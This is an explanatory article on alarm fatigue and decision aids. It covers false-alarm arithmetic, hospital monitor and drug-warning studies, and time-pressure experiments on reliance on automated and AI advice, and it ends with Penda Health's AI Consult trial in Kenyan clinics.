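Suppose one in 1,000 intervals contains an event, and a monitor detects 99% of events and stays silent in 95% of safe intervals. Over 100,000 intervals, it detects 99 of the 100 events but also gives false alarms in 5% of the 99,900 safe intervals, or 4,995. The positive predictive value is 99 ÷ (99 + 4,995), or about 2%.

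Even with perfect sensitivity, only 100 of 5,095 alarms would be true, which is still about 2%. Raising specificity from 95% to 99% would bring the figure to 9%. Safe intervals outnumber dangerous ones by 999 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. The same arithmetic applies to any frequent warning about a rare danger, including an AI agent's approval prompts.

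If each interval lasts a minute and a nurse has five patients, the nurse hears about 15 alarms an hour, and true alarms come slightly more than three hours apart on average. This workload is realistic, since *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 17 and 18 alarms per nurse per hour at the two larger of three Swedish emergency departments.

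### The cry-wolf effect

People respond less to an alarm after earlier ones have proved false, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. They may still hear the alarm but expect to find nothing wrong, whereas with habituation they stop noticing it.

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, had 138 students work on a demanding task while aircraft cockpit alarms went off. Depending on the student, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true, a pattern known as probability matching. The other 10% responded to all of the alarms or none.

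Probability matching is a poor strategy when missing an event does serious harm. Even if only 2% of alarms are true, checking every one is worthwhile if a missed event is more than about 50 times as bad as a wasted check. That is surely true of a stopped heart, though not of a pulse that is briefly a little fast. But a nurse who is busy with another patient can't check every alarm, so it is natural to skip the ones that have usually been false.

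A more sensitive alarm can lead to fewer responses because of the cry-wolf effect. Narrowing a heart monitor's limits makes it more sensitive but also adds false alarms. The table compares the monitor above with one that has wider limits, catches only 90% of events and is silent in 99.5% of safe intervals. The figures are based on the assumption that if a given percentage of alarms are true, staff respond to the same percentage of alarms.

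| Per 100,000 intervals, with 100 events | Narrow limits | Wide limits |
|---|---|---|
| Events that set off the alarm | 99 | 90 |
| False alarms | 4,995 | about 500 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 2% | 15% |
| Events that staff respond to | 2 | 14 |

The monitor with wide limits misses nine more events, but staff respond to seven times as many events with it. Real nurses do much better with either monitor because they can glance at the screen and they know the patient. The students also never faced alarms that were true less than a quarter of the time. The calculation therefore shows the direction of the effect but not its size.

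False alarms and missed events damage trust in different ways. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is trusting its silence. A nurse who ignores a beeping monitor isn't complying with it, while one who doesn't check on a patient because the monitor is quiet is relying on it. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested that these are separate dimensions of trust. If so, a hospital that silences false alarms may improve compliance, but it also needs to be sure that staff can safely rely on a quiet monitor.

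### How many monitor alarms are false

Ventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers and can kill. Experts reviewed 5,037 alarms for it from intensive care units in three US hospitals and judged 71% false. Syed and Yasaei used this collection to test an AI filter in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026). For abnormal heart rhythms in general, the review *Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* (2025) cites a report in which 88.8% of alarms were false. So between 11% and 29% of these alarms were true, a higher share than in the worked example but mostly lower than for the least reliable alarms in the student experiment.

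The Swedish emergency departments recorded 396,011 alarms in two months. About 85% were technical, meaning the monitor had lost its signal, for instance because an electrode had come loose. Johansson and colleagues could not tell how many of the remaining alarms were false, but they measured how long staff took to confirm them. The median was 11 seconds for severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones, and a quarter of the less severe alarms went unconfirmed for almost 15 minutes or longer.

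Staff also took longer to confirm alarms when alarms were frequent. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than one second for severe alarms and about 21 seconds for the others. These figures suggest that staff mostly neglect the alarms they consider minor, although one nurse, unprompted, brought up the boy who cried wolf. Giving minor alarms less attention is sensible if the monitor ranks severity correctly. But staff only have to press a button to confirm an alarm, so a quick confirmation doesn't prove that anyone examined the patient.

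Some true alarms also need no action, such as those for a patient whose heart rate always dips during sleep. Counts of false alarms leave these out. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) notes that no public dataset records whether each alarm led to treatment, so the share of alarms that are useful is less certain than the share that are true.

### When overriding a drug warning is justified

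Doctors override most warnings about drug interactions. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings in 2020. The software counts an override whenever the prescription goes ahead, whatever the doctor does next. In a third of the overrides, doctors said they would monitor the patient as the warning recommended, and in another 27% they said they would adjust the dose as recommended. If they did, most of the overrides followed the advice.

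Somebody has to review the cases to find the harmful overrides. At another large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of them, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. One pair of blood thinners produced half of the warnings. The software also looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored details such as the patient's electrocardiogram.

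Still, if the 3.2% rate held for all of the roughly 33,900 overrides, nearly 1,100 prescriptions needed a change. Prescribers accepted 79% of the pharmacists' recommendations, so they were usually willing to change a prescription when a person raised the problem.

In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, reviewers judged that one warning in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit, and the doctor had not acted in those cases. The study also cites earlier work in which up to 84% of overrides were appropriate, which leaves at least 16% that were not. A high override rate alone is therefore weak evidence about safety, because doctors may be right to override most warnings but also dismiss the few that matter out of habit. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) describes overriding as becoming automatic.

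Doctors do follow drug warnings that fit the patient. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025) found that most warnings in one hospital's system were correct about the drug, but many were irrelevant to the patient. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) studied a warning about common painkillers that appears only for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Prescribers accepted it 63% of the time overall, but 40% of the time when the patient had already taken such a painkiller and 96% when there was no record of one. They apparently treated past use without trouble as evidence against the warning, which is reasonable up to a point.

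### Fewer alarms at Boston Medical Center

The best-known attempt by a US hospital to cut monitor alarms in 2012 and 2013 came from Boston Medical Center. Deborah Whalen, a nurse practitioner, and her colleagues began with a cardiology unit where 28 monitored patients set off more than 12,500 audible alarms a day, or about 450 per patient, according to America's Essential Hospitals' *Sorting Sounds* (2014).

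The team widened the default limits only slightly. ECRI's *Getting a Handle on Telemetry Alarms* explains that the slow-heart alarm now sounded below 45 beats a minute instead of 50, and the fast-heart alarm above 130 instead of 120. The larger change was a rule that staff had to act on every audible alarm. Previously, heart-rate alarms had stopped by themselves when the rate returned to normal, so nurses waited for them to stop, and the same patient set them off repeatedly. Now they sounded until a nurse treated the patient or, with a second nurse's agreement, adjusted the limits to suit that patient. Some other warnings became silent messages on the screen. Nurses also replaced the electrodes every day to reduce false signals.

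Over the six-week pilot, audible alarms fell 89%, from 87,823 a week to 9,967, according to PatientCareLink's *Boston Medical Center Tackles Alarm Fatigue and Noise*. The share of nurses who found the noise acceptable rose from zero to 64%. The hospital's head of clinical engineering said staff also responded to more of the alarms.

The drop in noise is too large to be chance, but the evidence for safety is weaker. The hospital had no incident reports involving cardiac alarms after the change, but people file such reports only when they notice that something has gone wrong. The published accounts don't include measured response rates from before and after the change, and the unit had no comparison group. Replacing an audible alarm with an on-screen message also necessarily lowers the count of audible alarms, whether or not anyone reads the message.

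Changing default alarm settings may not be enough without Boston's rule about acting on every alarm. An intensive care unit for transplant and cardiac patients changed its alarm limits, added delays, disabled some alarms and retrained its nurses. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports that these changes did not reduce alarm fatigue enough. The unit's patients were probably sicker than Boston's, which could also explain the difference. But under the Boston rule, staff dealt with the cause of each repeated alarm, whereas new defaults and a training session leave that work to staff who have time for it.

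### Drug warnings ranked by severity

Another remedy is to make the serious warnings look and behave differently from the rest. In *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) compared 71,350 warnings at two academic hospitals that used the same database of interactions. One hospital sorted its warnings into tiers and blocked the most dangerous combinations, while the other showed all warnings the same way. Prescribers accepted 29% of warnings at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other.

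Prescribers at the tiered hospital accepted 100% of the most severe warnings because the system did not let them go ahead, compared with 34% at the other hospital. These warnings were only 0.2% of the total at the tiered hospital (Patient Safety Solutions, *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin’ the Web*, 2009), so they hardly affected the overall rate. Nearly all of the difference came from the middle tier, where acceptance was 29% at the tiered hospital and 10% at the other. But prescribers at the tiered hospital had to respond to these middle-tier warnings, while at the other hospital the warnings did not interrupt them. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of ranking the warnings from the effect of interrupting prescribers, and the two hospitals may have differed in other ways.

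Cutting the less serious warnings can raise the acceptance rate without leading prescribers to withdraw more orders. Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore switched off its intermediate interaction warnings in January 2014. Knight, Maygers and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, compared the five months before and after. The share of drug orders that triggered a warning fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Acceptance rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, but because there were fewer warnings, the number of orders that prescribers withdrew fell from 3,249 to 2,884.

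Among orders with a single warning, acceptance of interaction warnings rose only from 2.1% to 3.9%, even though the remaining ones were all severe. Acceptance of allergy warnings fell from 21.4% to 17.9%. Acceptance probably stayed low partly because many unhelpful warnings remained. After the change, 77% of single warnings concerned duplicate orders, including orders for drugs that doctors commonly reorder several times a day. All types of warning appeared in the same colour and font. Prescribers had also had about ten years to get used to clicking "override", and an email notice was unlikely to change that habit in five months.

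How much work it takes to override a warning seems to matter more. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, analysed 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged in 2024 at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions not issued |
|---|---|---|
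| Reminder | nothing | 1.0% |
| Warning | revise, or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | revise | 96.9% |

The levels covered different prescribing problems, which may explain part of the gap. A single dosing rule for a children's nasal spray accounts for 37% of all the prescriptions the system stopped, and most of those must have been at the warning level. Doctors may have found that rule easy to follow. Even so, they changed almost no prescriptions in response to alerts that required nothing of them.

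The Shanghai system also put its pharmacists under time pressure. When a doctor gave a reason and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to object before the system issued the prescription. The time ran out in 21% of the 1,384 cases sent to a pharmacist. Pharmacists approved about 80% of the rest. Many of the doctors' reasons were presumably sound, but pharmacists had little time to check them.

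### A near-mandatory stop that delayed treatment

If more people obey a warning when it is harder to override, hospitals could make the important ones nearly impossible to override. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial that began in August 2006, and published the results in 2010. They chose a warning against combining the blood thinner warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which clearly can do harm by raising the risk of bleeding.

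The trial randomly assigned 1,981 doctors and nurse practitioners at two Philadelphia hospitals to the new stop or to the usual practice, in which a pharmacist telephoned the prescriber. According to HealthExec's *CPOE hard-stop alerts have limitations*, prescribers could get round the stop by stating in the order that the antibiotic was meant to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia, or by bypassing the computer and calling the pharmacist. Penn Medicine, the university's medical centre, calls this a "nearly hard stop", made inconvenient on purpose.

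With the stop, prescribers did as intended and did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of 194 cases, compared with 14% of 148 cases without it. But the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early, after six months, because four patients in the group with the stop had not received a needed drug on time. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

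Accounts differ on how serious this was. Penn Medicine says none of the four was harmed, while Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people". Before the trial, the ethics board thought the stop would so obviously help that withholding it from the comparison group might be unethical.

The stop prevented about 85 more orders than usual practice would have (194 × 0.437) and caused four known delays, or one for every 21 orders prevented. If a delay is as bad as a serious bleed, the stop does more good than harm only if more than one in 21 of those orders would have caused a serious bleed. The trial measured reordering, not bleeds, so we can't tell from it whether that many would have. About 300 patients a year at these hospitals still receive both drugs, sometimes for good reasons such as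 HIV.

The trial shows that getting staff to obey more warnings doesn't necessarily improve care. If staff must comply with a warning that is sometimes wrong, its false alarms can delay or prevent treatment. Mandatory stops are therefore best kept for drug combinations that no patient should receive, and even these need a quick override for unforeseen cases.

Harm has also been reported outside the Philadelphia trial. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 69 studies and found that nearly all reported better prescribing. But it also mentions a warning meant to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, after which surgical infections rose. Studies that check only whether prescribers followed the computer's recommendations would miss this kind of result.

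### AI filters and the alarms they silence

AI could remove false alarms before staff hear them. Syed and Yasaei built a filter that examines the heart tracing and pulse signal from just before a ventricular tachycardia alarm, then keeps the alarm, silences it or refers it for review. The user sets a limit on what share of the silenced alarms may be real. With a limit of 5%, the filter silenced 74.8% of the false alarms in a test set and 1.5% of the real ones, or about two out of 137.

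Filtering would make the alarms much easier to believe. In the test, 137 of the 482 alarms were real (28%) before filtering, and about 135 of the remaining 222 were real (61%) afterwards. If nurses responded to the same percentage of alarms as were real, they would respond to 82 real alarms instead of 39. That gain would far outweigh the loss of the two real alarms that the filter silenced.

The limit caps the share of silenced alarms that are real, so a hospital would be wrong to read it as the share of real emergencies it might miss. In a larger analysis, the researchers relaxed the limit to 10%, and the filter silenced 10,138 alarms. The 690 real alarms among them made up 7% of the silenced alarms, which is within the limit, but 16% of all 4,323 real alarms. With the 5% limit, the filter silenced 105 of the real alarms.

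Filters also help less when the danger is rare. In a simulation in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM* (2026), a neural network cut the false alarm rate by 38% compared with fixed limits, but missed about 15% of events. The same cut would leave the monitor in the worked example with 3,077 false alarms for every 99 true ones, raising the share of true alarms only from 2% to 3%. Nurses would hear fewer alarms but have hardly more reason to believe any one of them.

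Neither study used a filter at the bedside, so they can't show how nurses would respond to one. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026), a review published in October, finds only limited evidence that AI monitoring reduces illness or deaths when hospitals use it. The main thing to watch in bedside trials is how much nurses rely on the filter. Nurses can check a false alarm and see that it was false, but nothing alerts them when the filter wrongly silences a real one, and those who have come to trust a quiet monitor have less reason to look in on the patient.

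The filter can also work badly for some patients even when its average error rate is acceptable. With the 5% limit, 2.9% of silenced alarms were real when all the signals were available, but 7.5% were real when the monitor had no usable pulse signal. The second figure is based on only 16 real alarms, but the risk was higher without a pulse signal in every run of the analysis. Such cases made up about 6% of the total, so a hospital could let the alarm sound in all of them and still keep most of the benefit.

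## Decision aids tested under time limits

Doctors who click past a drug warning may be short of time, or they may have learned that most warnings don't matter. It is hard to tell which from hospital records. Experimenters can separate the two explanations by giving people the same task and aid and changing only the time limit. The aid is usually advice on a screen, such as "threat" or "no threat" beside an X-ray of a suitcase. In these experiments, people with less time often follow the advice more. The difference from operating rooms, where checklists went unopened, may be that the participants did not have to fetch anything.

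### When following advice more often helps

Whether it helps to follow the advice more often depends on whether the aid is better than the hurried person. Suppose someone accepts the aid's answer in some share f of cases and uses their own judgement in the rest:

accuracy = f × aid's accuracy + (1 − f) × person's accuracy

Suppose also that the person is right 80% of the time when unhurried and 70% when hurried, and that hurrying raises f from 0.4 to 0.7.

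| | Aid is right 95% of the time | Aid is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Enough time, f = 0.4 | 86% | 72% |
| Hurried, f still 0.4 | 80% | 66% |
| Hurried, f = 0.7 | 88% | 63% |

Following the good aid more makes up for the whole loss from hurrying, but following the poor aid more increases that loss. The formula leaves out any skill at telling when the aid is wrong, which would improve all these figures.

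In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time depended more on the aid, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

In 2009, Rice and Keller found that people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they followed its advice and did as well as the aid or better. They had apparently used the extra time to second-guess correct advice. A follow-up, *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013), found that hurrying helped less when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense because a hurried person can still spot an easy target and has less to gain from the aid.

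*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* suggests that time pressure could make people rely more on a very reliable aid they under-use. That seems a poor idea outside the laboratory. It would work only if the aid stayed reliable, and an organisation sure of that could instead let the aid decide and give people time for the cases it handles badly.

### Luggage screening against the clock

In two laboratory experiments, people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray, either alone or with an aid of high or low reliability. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit hurt performance with or without an aid. When the advice came after people had inspected the X-ray, the shorter limit hurt only those working without an aid. The shorter limit never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid alone.

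These results support showing advice after people have looked for themselves. A likely reason is that people who have already seen "no threat" search less carefully, though the experiments don't establish this.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) directly measured how 45 novices searched X-rays of luggage by having them uncover each image a piece at a time with the mouse. Accuracy was 90.4% with a 10-second limit and 83.7% with a 5-second limit, mainly because hurried people missed more guns and knives. When a bag contained no weapon, people with an aid stopped searching sooner than people without one.

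But Rieger and colleagues found no sign that hurried people relied more on the aid. The aid was right 85% of the time, about as often as the hurried participants and less often than the unhurried ones, so people had little reason to follow it more. It lowered average accuracy from 88.3% to 86.3%. The researchers add that earlier studies set tighter time limits, which may have left people no choice but to accept the advice.

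### Sticking with whichever answer came first

The timing of advice also matters when the advice comes from AI. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logic rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Some participants saw the AI's answer from the start, while others had to give their own first.

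In an experiment with 316 people, some worked with on-screen countdown timers and some without. Among people who saw the AI's answer from the start, those with timers copied its wrong or inferior recommendations significantly more often than those without. They also copied these recommendations more often than people with timers who had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, a difference that was not significant without timers. Average accuracy was similar either way, because following the AI also gave people some right answers.

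In an earlier experiment, the same team switched the timers on and off for each person. People copied wrong or inferior recommendations 51% of the time without the timers and 56% with them, a small difference that could be chance (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with the timers on stayed quick after the timers were switched off, so the untimed periods were not a clean comparison. If the same happens at work, people may keep rushing for a while after a deadline has passed.

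Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, describe two other studies in which it mattered whether people saw the AI's answer before or after giving their own. In one, by Rastogi and colleagues, people saw the AI's prediction first and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, by Cao and colleagues, people answered first and were more likely to accept the AI's advice when they had more time. So hurried people may stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) attributes this to anchoring: people start from the first answer and adjust, which takes effort, so they stop too early when time is short.

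An experiment on matching faces seems to contradict the idea that people use tools less when time is short. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. They changed their answer on 17.7% of trials after a 2-second view and 14.8% after a 10-second view.

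The explanation is probably that the time limit applied to how long people saw the faces, not how long they took to answer. They therefore had worse evidence of their own and as long as they liked to consider the advice, whereas people in Cao's study had little time to reconsider.

People who see less make more mistakes, so they disagree more often with an accurate system. The published averages imply that first answers were right about 63% of the time after 2 seconds and 68% after 10. If people's mistakes were unrelated to the system's, they disagreed with it on about 39% of trials after 2 seconds and 35% after 10. If every changed answer was also a move towards the system's, they gave way in about 45% of disagreements after 2 seconds and 42% after 10. On these assumptions, more than half of the rise in changed answers came from people disagreeing with the system more often, rather than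 giving way more readily.

Participants still deferred to the system too rarely. Their final answers were right 78.9% of the time. They would have scored 92.3% by always accepting the system's answer, and the researchers had told them that figure. They were also poor at catching the system's errors. When it was wrong, seeing its answer cut their accuracy by 44% after a 2-second view and by 31% after a 10-second view. The difference between the two viewing times was not statistically significant, but there were only two such trials at each time limit, so Hua and colleagues could easily have missed a real effect.

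### Pathologists with ten seconds

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown.

The researchers measured reliance as the distance an expert had moved from the first estimate, as a share of that distance plus the distance still separating the final estimate from the AI's:

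reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

A reliance score of 0 means the expert ignored the AI, and 1 means the expert adopted its estimate. The average score was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small difference but one unlikely to be chance (p = 0.017). If an expert's first estimate was 20% and the AI's estimate was 40%, a score of 0.48 would mean a final estimate of 29.6%, and 0.54 would mean 30.8%. Some of the change between first and final estimates is unrelated to the AI, because experts rarely give exactly the same estimate two weeks apart.

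Experience mattered about as much as the time limit. Each step up a four-step experience scale, or roughly five years, was associated with a 0.06 drop in reliance.

Harmful agreement was equally common with and without the countdown. In 19 of 280 estimates in each condition, experts first placed an image on the correct side of the 25% threshold used to decide whether a sample is suitable for genetic testing, then followed the AI to the wrong side. These final estimates missed the true value by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes such errors worse. However, with 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely in size, the difference could well be due to chance.

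In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) report that experts relied more on AI advice that agreed with their own mistaken estimate. The countdown weakened this tendency, which the researchers had not expected. The AI also made experts more accurate overall. The results therefore support checking how often its advice is wrong, but not withholding that advice from hurried pathologists.

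Mastrianni and colleagues also found that AI recommendations helped in emergency medicine. They gave 35 clinicians a limited time to decide whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. With AI recommendations, clinicians made more correct decisions and took no longer, even though some of the recommendations were wrong. Everyone worked under a time limit, so the experiment can't show how they would have used the advice with more time.

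### Explanations when time is short

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft tested whether showing people how an aid reached its advice helps them avoid following wrong advice. Participants accepted or rejected advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They used the advice more accurately when the display showed more of the reasoning, and less accurately when they had 12 seconds instead of 25. Showing more reasoning did not reduce the loss of accuracy from the shorter limit, and the reasoning itself takes time to read.

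Explanations worked even worse in an experiment on fake hotel reviews. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024), 302 people judged whether reviews were genuine, saw an AI's verdict and then decided again. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw highlighted words or an explanation written by ChatGPT. Each person worked under three payment rules: 50 cents for each correct answer, the same with a loss of 80 cents for each wrong one, and 50 cents for a correct answer only if it came within 30 seconds.

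With the time limit, people who saw ChatGPT's explanations were significantly worse at accepting correct advice and at rejecting wrong advice. So hurrying made them worse at telling good advice from bad, not simply more compliant. They spent only about 20 seconds on each review, although the limit was 30. The threat of losing money did not make people deliberate longer, since they took about 30 seconds with or without it.

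This was a harsh test of explanations because the researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right only half the time, and ChatGPT could write an explanation for either verdict. The explanations therefore gave readers little help in judging whether the AI was right.

Even without a deadline, explanations don't reliably protect people from wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), much of the extra agreement that explanations produced was with wrong predictions. People seem to treat an explanation more as another reason to agree than as something to check.

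*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses rated their concern about ten intensive-care patients, with and without an AI's prediction of an emergency. Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. The score measures how well they distinguished emergencies from other cases, so a fall of about 100% means they could no longer tell them apart. Adding notes that highlighted the relevant medical data made no significant difference. The study did not compare time limits, so it is not evidence that hurrying makes misleading predictions more harmful.

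### What a countdown leaves out

Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are usually short of time because of their caseload rather than a time limit on each case. They can therefore spend longer on a hard case and less on an easy one, which a fixed limit per case prevents. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which a time limit for a whole batch did more harm than a limit for each item, so these experiments could understate the effect of a busy day.

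Laboratory tasks also make danger far more common than it is in real work. Half of the bags in the 2021 luggage experiment contained a weapon. The aid detected 29 of every 30 weapons and gave false alarms for 8 of every 30 safe bags, so 78% of its warnings were correct. If only one bag in 1,000 contained a weapon, fewer than one warning in 250 would be correct. A real screener would therefore have much less reason than the participants to trust the aid's warnings.

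Participants in these experiments lost a small bonus at most for their mistakes, and few of them did such work for a living. The direction of the results is therefore more trustworthy than their size.

### Advice in view and tools that take an extra step

In most of these experiments, people could reject the aid's advice but could hardly avoid seeing it, whereas an anaesthetist can easily leave a checklist in its drawer. Agreeing with advice on a screen is also quicker than working out the answer, but reading a checklist is slower, at least at first, than working from memory. People who take the quickest course when time is short would therefore follow the advice and skip the checklist.

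Two studies count against the simpler explanation that any extra step puts hurried people off. In one, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions, with an optional automated planner. Participants used the planner significantly more under time pressure.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found much the same with AI. They gave 40 experienced developers either one hour or four hours to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. They recorded each developer's steps, estimated how many the work would have taken without AI, and calculated the share that AI had saved. A developer who took 11 steps to do a 20-step job would score 0.45. Developers with one hour averaged 0.451, and those with four hours averaged 0.308 (p = 0.018).

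Both tools took an extra step to use, but they saved work straight away. Most safety tools take time now to prevent a loss that may never come. A deadline may therefore lead people to use more AI and check it less. The developers with one hour reused the AI's output more directly, with less back-and-forth. In general, those who handed over more of the work understood their finished code less well. The exceptions relied heavily on AI but used it to learn about unfamiliar parts of the task, and they understood their code well.

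None of these experiments varied both the time limit and the effort needed to see the advice, so the explanation remains untested. A direct test would give hurried people the same advice either on the screen or behind a button, and count how many pressed the button.

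## An AI safety check for clinicians in Kenya

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has a tool called AI Consult that uses a language model to look for mistakes in a clinician's notes during a patient's visit. Clinicians first had to press a button to get its advice, but later it appeared on the screen automatically. Even then, they initially left almost as many serious warnings unresolved as colleagues who couldn't see them. They left fewer unresolved only after Penda fixed technical problems and campaigned to change clinicians' habits.

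Most of these clinicians are clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after three years of training and a one-year internship. Penda's clinics handle more than 1,000 visits a day, from colds to chest pain.

### A button that confident clinicians skipped

To use the first version, introduced in February 2024, clinicians pressed a button, chose a type of feedback and read the model's comments. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) put it at about 60%. Clinicians tended to skip the button when a case looked familiar, much as anaesthetists left the crisis card in its drawer because they thought they knew what to do.

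Clinicians who asked the AI for feedback often made no changes after receiving it. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for the longest form of feedback. In 62% of them, the clinician changed nothing in response. The reviewers found a safety concern in the first notes of 547 visits. The advice led clinicians to fully or partly remove the risk in 118 of these, but they left it in place in 362 despite helpful advice.

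The same review found that clinicians followed 58% of the harmful advice (67 of 115 cases) and only 22% of the beneficial advice. Part of this gap may arise because clinicians usually changed nothing, rather than because they failed to tell good advice from bad. When the researchers rechecked the most serious cases, most were omissions, such as the model endorsing a wrong treatment that was already in the notes. In such a case, a clinician who changed nothing would count as having followed harmful advice.

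### How the automatic version works

Penda introduced the second version in January 2025. It built the tool with the supplier of its medical records software, using OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and OpenAI provided computing credits and technical guidance. The software sends the notes to the model whenever the clinician finishes a key section, such as the diagnosis, and moves to another. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means no concern. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow bell. Red is for the most serious problems and, as with tiered drug warnings, only these interrupt the work, with a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

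Suppose a mother brings in a three-year-old with a cough and a runny nose. The clinician types up the history and examination and clicks on the next section. A red pop-up appears because the notes contain no temperature or breathing rate. The clinician measures both, finds them normal and enters them. The alert turns yellow, with a suggestion to ask how long the cough has lasted, but the clinician doesn't open it. A diagnosis of a common cold gets a green tick. Then the clinician prescribes an antibiotic, and a second red pop-up appears with an explanation that antibiotics don't help against a viral cold. The clinician can delete the prescription, after which the model checks again and will probably return green, or acknowledge the warning and prescribe the antibiotic anyway.

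Ignoring a yellow bell can be harmful too. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinician, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow bell about his fast heart rate led her to listen to his chest. She heard a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri said she would otherwise have sent him home.

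Much of the design work went into timing and thresholds. Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change. Early versions also gave too many red warnings about gaps in the patient's history, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those warnings. Penda later added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was coming.

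### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied the automatic version in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to have the tool, so 57 had it and 49 did not. A panel of 108 physicians then used the notes to rate 5,666 randomly chosen visits, without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They scored the history, tests, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

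In the main period, from March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply these error rates:

| | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | about 35% | about 29% |
| Treatment | about 57% | about 49% |

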